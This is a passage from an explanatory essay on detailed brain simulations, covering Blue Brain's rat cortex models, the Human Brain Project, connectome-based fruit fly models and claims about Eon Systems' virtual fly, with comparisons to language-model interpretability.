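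Markram and colleagues modelled the hind-limb cortex of a two-week-old rat, but many of the recordings they compared it with came from adult animals, other regions of the cortex and sometimes other species. They were surprised that the model matched these recordings, and inferred that the recorded phenomena arise from fundamental properties of cortical circuits. If so, much of the detail specific to that region and age was not needed to reproduce the phenomena, and a far simpler model might have done as well.

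### From 31,000 neurons to 4.2 million

The project's next cortical model was about 140 times larger, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. It covers the rat's primary touch cortex except for the whisker area. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was built, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its activity.

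Isbister and colleagues took care not to make the network behave by adjusting its parts. Once they had set the strength of a synapse from recordings of single connections, they did not change it to improve the activity of the whole. This left ten free parameters, all describing input from the missing parts of the brain. Each neuron received a fluctuating excitatory input *g* that follows

d*g*/d*t* = −(*g* − *g*₀)/τ + √*D* χ(*t*)

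The first term pulls *g* back towards its average, *g*₀, at a speed set by τ. The second adds random noise, χ(*t*), whose size depends on *D*. Nine of the parameters set the average input to nine groups of neurons, and the tenth sets the size of the fluctuations relative to that average. The model uses independent noise for each neuron in place of the inputs a living rat's neurons would receive, which depend on what the animal is seeing, doing and expecting.

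With this arrangement the team recreated five laboratory experiments, two of which it had used for calibration. In comments the journal eLife published alongside the papers, one reviewer of Isbister and colleagues objected that the model tended to fall into highly synchronised activity, which "could be called epileptic-like", unless its neurons fired much less often than recorded neurons. In simulations of the whole region, activity was stable when the team aimed for 25 percent of the recorded firing rates, but at 30 percent the entire network fired in bursts.

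The team replied that the recorded rates are too high, because electrodes outside the cells mostly pick up the larger and more active neurons. Recordings from individually selected cells in the whisker cortex have given rates up to ten times lower. The reply is reasonable, but some of the evidence for the size of the bias comes from a study that used the same model.

The same reviewer asked "what do we learn from this work conceptually". The simulated cortex was not helping an animal perform a task or perceive anything relevant to it, and only one of the paper's figures showed simulations of the whole region. eLife called the results solid in its summary but noted that the team could probably have obtained them with a much smaller portion of the model. Isbister and colleagues answered that they would have liked to go further, but their main goal was to give other researchers a well-tested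 model to build on. The reviewer accepted the revised paper as a step forward and a useful resource, but noted that most of the limitations remained.

Reviewers of the anatomy were also divided. One found that the wiring disagreed with measurements in about half of the comparisons, which is worrying because many later studies depend on it. Another saw "no clear pathway" from this kind of model to the specific function of the areas it covers. Reimann and colleagues replied that they had concentrated on features common to mammalian cortex, and that later versions could use more specific data to compare, for example, young rats with adults. Such a comparison would show how the circuits differ in structure, but researchers would still have to work out what the differences do.

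Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* describes the mission as complete because the team had developed the main algorithms for building "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". The nine achievements it lists are all methods, such as growing artificial dendrites, recreating a connectome and simulating a whole mouse brain, rather than findings about how a brain works. Since 2025, a non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, has offered virtual laboratories where other researchers can build and run such copies.

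### The promise of a simulated human brain

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 with a far larger target. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (first published in Nature in 2023), Markram said the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many as the rat cortex reconstruction that Blue Brain published in 2015.

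The grant proposal was more cautious. According to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the proposal promised computing infrastructure for a worldwide research effort, "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project was due to receive €1 billion but got €607 million. Scientific American attributes €406 million of this to the EU, whereas Pipa and colleagues count the full €607 million as EU funding.

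In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the project's research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists, or several hundred by Pipa and colleagues' count, signed an open letter to the European Commission. They complained that the project was poorly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific aims, and they asked for an independent review of its management and science. Markram thought some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

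In March 2015, a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project recommended a smaller number of concrete, achievable goals, money for research groups outside the project, and the return of cognitive neuroscience. By then the board of directors had voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body.

The project turned towards tools and data. In 2016 it launched six computing platforms for work such as brain simulation and robotics. It later joined them into EBRAINS, an online service that gives researchers data, models and access to supercomputers. Its Human Brain Atlas maps about 200 regions from post-mortem brains and accounts for differences between people.

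The project's most advanced medical application is a model of an individual patient's brain, built from scans, that is meant to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Researchers enrolled 356 people at 11 French hospitals in a trial of the model, but the results had not yet been reported when Pipa and colleagues wrote their assessment. The model represents the average activity of populations of neurons and does not simulate individual cells, as the project had promised to do.

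Pipa and four other experts assessed the project very positively for the European Commission. They credit it with more than 3,000 publications, "impressive results" and a transformative effect on several fields. It exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. But they acknowledge that the human brain "is still not fully understood", and that linking its microscopic workings to behaviour is at an early stage.

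The experts praised the project because they judged it mainly as an effort to build infrastructure, and it did that well. It did not achieve its original goal of simulating the whole human brain.

### Bad management or a bad idea

How much this failure counts against detailed simulation depends on its causes. The fight over cognitive neuroscience, the disputes about money and the repeated changes of management between 2016 and 2020 would have damaged a project with any scientific programme. These problems offer lessons about running large collaborations, but they don't support citing the Human Brain Project as proof that brains are hard to understand.

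Other complaints were about the science. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist in Göttingen who left after signing the letter, told Scientific American that he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, said the project lacked a list of reasonable questions: "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain." John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health, was more sympathetic. He thinks large projects are justified in collecting data without a hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

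Comparing the Human Brain Project with Blue Brain partly separates the two kinds of failure. Blue Brain had the same founder and much the same scientific approach, but it kept one director and had Swiss government funding for almost 20 years. A reviewer still asked what its largest cortical model taught conceptually. Poor management therefore cannot be the only reason so much detail has produced so little explanation.

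Neither project built a copy complete enough to do what a brain does, so neither fully tested whether a faithful copy would bring understanding. Language models are evidence that it would not, because people can copy them exactly and still don't fully understand them.

### More computing power

Limited computing power is no longer a good explanation for the shortcomings of brain simulations. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle, Japan's University of Electro-Communications and other institutions ran a model of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, roughly twice as many of each as Blue Brain's largest cortical model.

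For models of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the links between processors to be tighter hardware limits than processing power. They regard lack of data as more fundamental than the hardware limits. Better hardware doesn't correct a model's wrong synapses, and researchers very rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings of activity from the same animal.

### Which details matter

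Better data would not settle which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central, unresolved question, with candidates ranging from gap junctions and individual proteins to glia. They propose collecting as much data as possible from worms, fish larvae and flies, then finding out by experiment which details are essential.

Finding out which details are necessary would be slow even with a faithful model. Markram and colleagues list seven things their 2015 model omitted: gap junctions, receptors, glia, blood vessels, neuromodulation, plasticity and the mechanisms that keep activity stable. Including or omitting each one gives 2⁷ = 128 possible models. Removing them one at a time would take only seven trials, but if two mechanisms can compensate for each other, removing either one alone will make it look unnecessary.

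An experiment by Isbister and colleagues shows that the answer also depends on what researchers choose to measure. Electron microscopy of mouse cortex had revealed that one kind of inhibitory neuron forms synapses mainly near the cell bodies of its target cells, while another connects preferentially to other inhibitory neurons. A rule that places synapses wherever branches touch does not reproduce these patterns, so the team rewired the model to include them and compared the two versions.

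During spontaneous activity, most groups of excitatory neurons needed about the same outside input as before to reach their target firing rates. After a simulated whisker flick, however, responses were much stronger in the upper layers and slightly weaker in the deep layers. Someone who looked only at those groups during spontaneous activity might therefore have wrongly concluded that the preferences could be left out.

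Whether this difference matters depends on what the circuit is for. Judging that requires a theory of the circuit's task, the top of Marr's three levels, and adding detail to the model does not provide one. Whittington and Dorrell can guess that ion channels and dendrites rarely matter because they have decided to explain the algorithm. Without a decision about what to explain, the only safe policy is to include everything, as Blue Brain more or less did.

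Interpretability researchers start with every detail of a network and have to decide which to ignore. They could isolate the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses Mary over John, and ignore most of the network, because they had already specified the behaviour they wanted to explain. When nobody has described the behaviour, as with a failure that has never appeared in testing, researchers can have all the weights without knowing which to examine.

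### Experiments that only a copy permits

A simulated copy of a circuit need not be an explanation in itself to be useful, because it allows experiments that nobody could do in tissue. Markram and colleagues silenced whole layers and types of cell in turn, and found that blocking the upper layers pushed the circuit towards synchronised bursts, while blocking the deeper ones had the opposite effect. They also simulated circuits of 10 to 1,000 minicolumns (narrow vertical groups of neurons). The behaviour they were tracking stopped changing at about 300 minicolumns, roughly the size of the piece of cortex they had modelled. Isbister and colleagues' rewiring is another such experiment, since nobody can change the connection preferences of one class of neuron in a living rat and keep everything else the same.

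A copy also helps researchers check their instruments. They use software to work out from an electrode's signal which neuron fired and when, but in a real brain they usually can't verify the answer. In the model, they can record with virtual electrodes and count the spikes the software misses, because the simulation gives them a record of every spike.

Detailed models can lead to simple ones. The three-feature account of when a rat's cortical neuron spikes came from detailed simulations of such cells. On this view, Blue Brain's detailed model should be used to find simpler ones, and it would be a mistake to stop once it runs.

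However, an experiment on a copy is informative about the brain only if the copy is accurate in the ways that affect the result. The calcium result is convincing because the team repeated it in real brain slices. Isbister and colleagues have set out how experimenters might test each of their quantitative predictions in living animals, but until someone does, the predictions rest on wiring that disagreed with the data in about half of the reviewer's comparisons. Interpretability researchers do not have this problem, because they experiment on the language model itself.

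## The fruit fly: how far wiring predicts function

Blue Brain calculated the wiring of a piece of cortex and modeled each neuron in great biological detail. Fruit fly models instead start from the actual wiring of a fly and use neurons so simple that the same equation describes every one. These models have worked surprisingly well on several narrow tests. We would expect them to fail if a connectome left out as much as Bargmann and Marder feared, but the modelers always had to add something to the wiring, either a few assumptions or knowledge of what the circuit is for.

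### Three maps of a fly

FlyWire, the female brain map published in 2024, contains about 139,000 neurons. The Transmitter describes it as a table with one row and one column per neuron, in which most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons do not touch. The map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the motor neurons for the legs and wings, which lie in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers had mapped the cord in other flies but could match only a minority of the neurons that run between the brain and the cord.

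Two maps from 2026 close this gap. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June, covers the brain and cord of a single female, with about 160,000 neurons expected in all. The team has identified the cells on both sides of only 18 percent of the synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* in September, maps about 166,700 neurons in the male. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who worked on the male map at Google, describe it in *A connectomics milestone* as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with 125 million connections. By comparing the neurons that both sexes have, researchers can now begin to see how much wiring differs between individuals.

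The brain-and-cord team also tried to infer function directly from the map. In a simple linear model, they fed a steady signal into one neuron and calculated how strongly every other neuron would eventually respond. They weighted each connection by its share of the receiving cell's synapses. The 24 billion scores suggest that the neurons driving a fly's muscles and glands respond mainly to sense organs in the same part of the body. But the scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish a neuron that excites a muscle from one that inhibits it, and the team warns that they "are no substitute for experiments".

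### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire into something they could run. Their model contains the 127,400 neurons that people had checked by then. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, leaks back towards a resting voltage, and fires a spike if the voltage reaches a threshold. The voltage *v* of neuron *i* follows

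d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*_rest)) / *T*

Here *g*ᵢ is the recent input from other neurons, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. The term in the inner brackets pulls the voltage back to its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *T*, which is 20 milliseconds, sets the pace. At −45 millivolts the neuron spikes, returns to rest and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Whenever neuron *j* spikes, *g*ᵢ changes by

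*w*ⱼᵢ = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from *j* to *i*) × 0.275 mV

The number of synapses comes from the map, and the sign comes from software that uses a synapse's appearance in the electron microscope images to predict which transmitter it releases. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They took the voltages and time constants from earlier experiments and models.

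The only number left to tune was the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. At that value, most single connections are too weak to make a neuron fire. Because the input fades while the voltage is still rising, the voltage peaks at only about 16 percent of the initial jump in *g*ᵢ. The voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire, which takes a jump of about 44 millivolts, or a spike arriving through 162 synapses at once. Weaker inputs make a neuron fire only if several of them arrive close together.

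No neuron in this model fires until someone activates one, so in each experiment researchers switch on chosen sensory neurons and see which others fire. Simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so repeating the experiments doesn't require a supercomputer.

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the simulated fly, MN9 fired. Even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded.

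The team had chosen the model's constant for synapse strength so that sugar would drive MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate, which means MN9's firing was not in itself a prediction. Better evidence comes from a control in which the team shuffled the connection weights at random and ran the simulation again. Sugar activated MN9 every time with the real weights, but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. Tuning the constant to the real network gave it some advantage, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

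The team then tested the model against living flies. For each of 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, they bred flies in which light would activate that type, and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but always predicting "no" would have been right for 87 percent, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. It is more impressive that ten of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, since 11 types chosen at random would have included one or two that affect the proboscis.

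Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 percent were correct. Some press accounts give 95 percent, which may come from the screen alone. Excluding the screen's predictions, accuracy falls to 84 percent, which is probably the fairest single figure for how well the model does on neurons that matter to the behaviour.

Some of the correct predictions were new. Biologists had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, but unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. When Shiu and colleagues activated the Ir94e neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to dilute sugar but still extended it to concentrated sugar, as the model had predicted.

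The team also applied the model, without retuning it, to the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to an interneuron called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1, although someone reading the map would expect both to, and recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. The second group also excites three apparently inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1. When the team silenced those three in the model, the second group activated aBN1 too.

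This is an explanation as well as a working simulation, and it predicts what would happen if someone silenced the same three neurons in a fly, which Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried.

### Why the fly seems to do better than the worm

In the worm, Randi and colleagues found that a simulation based on wiring predicted the sizes of neurons' responses worse than guessing the average would have. The fly model's 91 percent is not directly comparable, because the two teams used different tests. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron responds at all, or whether a response goes up or down. They do not trust their model's absolute firing rates, so its response sizes might also match recordings poorly. The results therefore show that wiring and signs can be enough to identify the main neurons in a reflex, but not that wiring determines more in a fly than in a worm.

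The fly model's mistakes also fit what biologists learned from the worm. A cell type called Usnea is important for feeding in living flies, but the model predicted no role for it. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. In Usnea alone, they reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if the cell type had been silenced.

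Another failure comes from the model's assumption that neurons are silent at rest. A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis even though it seems to be inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues think that Phantom silences a second inhibitory cell that normally suppresses the neurons driving MN9. In the model, the second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

The model is more sensitive to whether synapses excite or inhibit than to how strong they are. Reducing or increasing the strength of every synapse by 30 percent lowered its accuracy only to 85 or 88 percent. Glutamate excites some neurons and inhibits others, but the team had assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it always excites, bitter taste and Ir94e no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1 to 16 percent.

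### Adding a known task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the missing properties by training the network to do what the circuit does in a fly.

1. They combined maps of parts of the fly's optic lobe, which processes vision, into a wiring diagram of 64 cell types.
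2. A fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, with a column of neurons behind each. The team assumed that every column had the same wiring and copied it across 721 columns, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.
3. They fixed which neurons connect, the number of synapses in each connection, and its sign. They left unknown how quickly each cell type responds, its resting voltage, and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types.
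4. They showed the network film clips and trained it to report the direction and speed of movement at each point in the image. The training method was the one used for artificial networks, but it could change only the unknown values.

The weight of a connection was

weight = sign × strength for that pair of cell types × number of synapses

Ten synapses from one cell type to another therefore count for exactly twice as much as five. Because all neurons of a type share the same values, the model has only 734 parameters to train, instead of the more than one million it would have without the wiring diagram.

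The team trained 50 such networks without using any recordings of neural activity. The networks ended up with different values, and the team compared them with 26 published studies of neurons in living flies. The networks' typical response correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. The best single network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, and that T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones.

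The T4 cells in the best networks work much like the three-neuron circuit described earlier, in which an inhibitory signal arrives late. A T4 cell that detects upward movement receives fast excitatory input from the middle of its patch of the image and slow inhibitory input from the top. A bright edge moving up crosses the middle first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, but because the inhibition is slow, it reaches the cell at about the same time as the excitation and cancels much of it. Experiments in flies had already pointed to this mechanism.

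Lappalainen and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. Networks with the full wiring diagram but random values for everything else still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but they were poor at predicting which cells detect direction. Predicting direction detection required training on the task. Networks trained on the task predicted neural activity poorly when their wiring diagram showed only which cell types connect, not which individual neurons do. Predicting the preferred direction correctly also required the number of synapses.

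### The same wiring with the wrong mechanism

Even the wiring and the task together did not determine how the circuit works. The 50 networks fell into three groups: the T4 cells that detect upward movement in a real fly detected upward movement in the first group, downward movement in the second, and no particular direction in the third. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than half a percent. In the second group, two types of cell that feed into T4 had swapped roles, so the one that should prefer light preferred dark, and vice versa.

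Picking the right group was easy because biologists have known for years what T4 does. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee of the first version objected that the method needs extra knowledge from recordings to separate realistic networks from unrealistic ones, and that this knowledge may be hard to get for other circuits. The objection is correct, but the experiment also shows that a little knowledge about one cell can help predict others. Once the team kept only the networks in which T4 preferred the right direction, the two cells feeding into it had the right preferences too.

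The networks also suggest that a cell type called TmY3 detects movement by a route separate from T4 and T5, which nobody had suspected. Referees asked for an experiment to test this, and one said that otherwise the study had not yet produced major new insights into fly vision.

Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because brains are sparsely wired, and they tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They recorded which units in a network were connected, trained a second network with the same connections but without the first network's weights, and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also supplied rough estimates of the weights, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

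Another referee doubted that the low figure shows the networks use different mechanisms. In a dense network, nothing distinguishes one unit from its neighbours, so two networks may use the same mechanism with the units in different places. Either way, a list of which units connect is nearly useless for understanding an artificial network in which almost all of them do. Researchers can study such networks only because they also have the weights.

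### Compass, walking and grooming

A ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass. At any moment one stretch of the ring is active, and as the fly turns, the activity moves around the ring, tracking the rotation. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) cites the ring as an example of wiring that closely matches its function. Shiu and colleagues mention that a model with neurons like theirs had already reproduced the ring's activity accurately. But theorists had proposed rings of this kind long before anyone found one in a fly, so researchers knew what to look for.

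Walking is harder because the circuit has to produce a rhythm and lies mostly in the nerve cord. John Tuthill of the University of Washington told The Transmitter that an approach similar to Lappalainen's had identified a circuit that seems to control walking. *Segmentally repeated ventral nerve cord circuits drive different leg rubbing behaviors* (2026) reports that models based on wiring have identified candidate circuits for rhythmic leg movements. These are only candidates because a rhythm is easy to produce in a model. Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other and gradually tire will alternate whether or not a real leg works that way.

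Flies also use their legs to clean themselves. *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming* (2026) describes a set of inhibitory circuits whose parts are hard to switch on and off individually, because biologists have few genetic tools for them. The researchers modelled each group of related neurons as a single unit, based the weights on the number of synapses, and left whatever excites these groups as a black box. The model is useful because experiments on these circuits are difficult, but that also makes it hard to check.

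The circuits for cleaning the head are better known. Touching a bristle makes a fly groom that spot. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) used a full brain reconstruction to trace how bristle neurons connect to the circuits that aim the movement. The review *Connectomes* (2026) treats head grooming and taste as typical of research outside vision, where wiring diagrams have more often confirmed and completed what researchers expected than revealed surprises.

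Tuthill made the same point about simulations, saying that most published ones have concerned simple functions that people already understood from recordings. This makes their success less surprising, but it is a sensible way to start, because a prediction about an unknown circuit can't be checked until somebody does the experiment. Sebastian Seung, who argued for connectomes in the 2012 debate with Movshon, has since made predictions about circuits that are not yet understood. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring alone to argue that six little-known cell types in the optic lobe help a fly to see shapes, and left others to test this.

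### Similar wiring, different responses

In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded how 43 types of neuron in the fly's visual system respond to images and compared the responses with predictions based on the wiring. The predictions were good for some properties, such as whether a cell prefers lines at a certain angle, but surprisingly poor for the size of a cell's receptive field, the part of the scene it responds to. The recordings did not support the assumption, made in many models, that a neuron with wide branches responds to a wide area.

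They also found that neurons with similar connections do not necessarily respond in similar ways. A conference abstract on the same work, Currier (2025), *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, adds that neurons with similar responses do tend to have similar connections. Both findings can hold because neurons with similar connections can fall into several groups that respond differently. Knowing a neuron's connections therefore narrows down what it might do, but the remaining differences can be important.

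Part of the reason is that synapse counts are an imperfect guide to influence, as in the worm's touch reflex. According to Currier, summing the activity of a neuron's inputs, weighted by synapse count, predicts its response poorly. A neuron's strongest inputs tend to respond to the same things as one another, so together they have more influence than their share of the synapses suggests. Shiu and colleagues' model depends heavily on such sums. Training could partly correct for the problem in Lappalainen and colleagues' model, because it set a separate connection strength for each pair of cell types.

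Clandinin compared these simulations to a pointillist painting, which makes sense from a distance although a single dot means little. The comparison fits the other results fairly well. The fly models are good at identifying which neurons take part in a behaviour and in which direction they influence it, but are less reliable about exactly what a single neuron does.

The assumption that every column of the eye is identical is also only roughly true. *Imprecision in Vision* (2026) examined the inputs to a cell type called Tm9 across almost a whole optic lobe. Some inputs are present in every column, while others are present in only some columns, with no apparent pattern. The columns may therefore not all process the image in the same way.

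None of these models includes electrical synapses, which the fly maps do not show. Eve Marder told The Transmitter that a diagram without them will be missing many parallel pathways, and researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia are developing markers that would make these synapses visible. The models also omit neuromodulation and learning. A connectome records one moment in an animal's life, and Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at Janelia, finds it odd to design a model that ignores how connections change with experience, since "that is what makes a brain a brain". Models may soon get better at including learning. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a map of part of the hindbrain with other data to model how the animal learns.

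### Faithful to the wiring or to the behaviour

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory argues against copying the wiring as closely as possible, because the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match recorded behaviour and responses. Each connectome also comes from one animal, so a model that copies it exactly may reproduce that fly's peculiarities and miss the general principle.

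Before the full fly map existed, Cowley's team disabled different sets of visual neurons in male flies and recorded how their courtship changed. They then trained an artificial network to show the same changes when the corresponding units were removed. When the map came out, it confirmed some of the network's predictions. A model can therefore predict part of the wiring without being trained on it, provided that its training includes perturbations as well as normal behaviour.

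According to the referees, an ordinary artificial network that learned its own connections detected movement much better than Lappalainen's networks, which had to use the fly's. The fly's wiring therefore made the task harder to learn, but it also allowed individual cells in the model to respond like the same cells in a fly. This makes the connectome useful for studying how a fly detects motion, despite the worse score, but not for simply building a good motion detector.

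### Which of these advantages interpretability has

The first thing that helped the fly researchers was repetition. The optic lobe repeats the same few dozen cell types, so 734 numbers could describe more than 45,000 neurons. Individual flies are also similar enough that Shiu and colleagues could build a model from one animal and test it in others. Image networks repeat their detectors much as the optic lobe does, and a language model applies the same weights to every word. Within those weights, though, researchers have no list of unit types comparable to the fly's 64. They already have every weight, so they don't need repetition to fill in missing numbers, but it would greatly reduce how much they have to explain.

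The fly researchers also had the advantage of knowing what their circuits were for. Interpretability researchers have this advantage for narrow behaviours, such as GPT-2 small's choice of Mary over John, but mostly lack it for a whole language model. Knowing the task is not enough by itself. The networks with the swapped cells had the right task and the right wiring, and researchers could tell they were wrong only from what was known about real T4 cells.

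The predictions were tested in living flies, and interpretability researchers are far better placed to run such tests, for the reasons Olah gives. Shiu and colleagues needed specially bred flies for each type of neuron they wanted to activate, and they could not match some types in the feeding region to the map at all. But interpretability researchers don't have decades of earlier work to compare their answers with. Lappalainen and colleagues could check their networks against 26 studies by people who had recorded from the same cells for other reasons. A researcher who claims to have found what a feature in a new language model represents usually has to design the test as well.

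The search may also have been easier because activity in the fly's brain seems to reach few neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) used the wiring to estimate how activity would spread, and found that it mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons, although experiments have yet to confirm this. Shiu and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this, since strong sugar input reached fewer than 0.4 percent of the neurons. They could therefore look for an explanation among a few hundred cells. In a language model, because of superposition, researchers have to separate the features before they can hope to find such a small set of relevant parts.

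## Why matching behaviour does not identify a mechanism

In March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, then walks on and starts to eat. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted, attributes these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and says that no earlier whole-brain emulation had linked sensing to movement and movement back to sensing.

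An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, so calling the virtual fly an emulation meant claiming that it walks and grooms for the same reasons as a real one. A video of the virtual fly can't establish this, because very different mechanisms can produce the same movements.

### What Eon joined together

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as a combination of published parts. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model of identical spiking neurons, with Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints. The parts exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

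1. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg or dust landing on an antenna, activate the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how other neurons respond.
3. The software reads a few output neurons. Two of them steer, one sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these signals into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

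The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the leg movements would look realistic whatever replaced the simulated brain, provided it issued sensible commands to turn and move forward. Realistic leg movements are therefore no evidence about the simulated brain. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon used a few of them and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which can be used to predict where the car will go without a model of the engine.

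Eon's technical account claims much less than the announcement. It calls the visual system's activity somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does, and says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, similarly conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

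Machine learning had produced the walking in Eon's fruit fly simulation, but press coverage missed this. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

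### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), a deliberately absurd version in which they connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. A fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how these were changing. Brunton's team mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else. They based the strength of each connection between worm neurons on the number of synapses, and its sign on the transmitter. An artificial network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The team trained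 the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the recorded joint movements of real flies.

The fly walked realistically. The team had fixed the random mixing and the worm's connections beforehand, so training could change only the decoder. The worm's neurons needed only to supply signals varied enough for the decoder to work with. This arrangement is known as reservoir computing.

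A decoder needs surprisingly little from a reservoir. Suppose that one neuron's activity follows sin *t* and another's follows cos *t* as the fly steps. Adding three times the first to four times the second gives

3 sin *t* + 4 cos *t* = 5 sin(*t* + 53°)

Adding the two neurons' signals with different weights can produce a rhythm of any size and timing, so a decoder could drive all six legs from the same two neurons, each leg at its own point in the cycle. The rhythm need not originate in the worm's neurons, because sensors in the moving legs send a rhythm into them and the decoder reads it back out. The real decoder had several layers, so it could also do much more than add signals.

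In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton's team concluded that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's. One of the three reviewers whose comments eLife published with the paper pointed out that the team had not tested this, and asked them to replace or shuffle the worm's connections. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might contain useful rhythm generators. For a similar reason, the third doubted that the model was "scientifically meaningless", and suspected that the worm's brain would do worse at a task such as navigating by sight.

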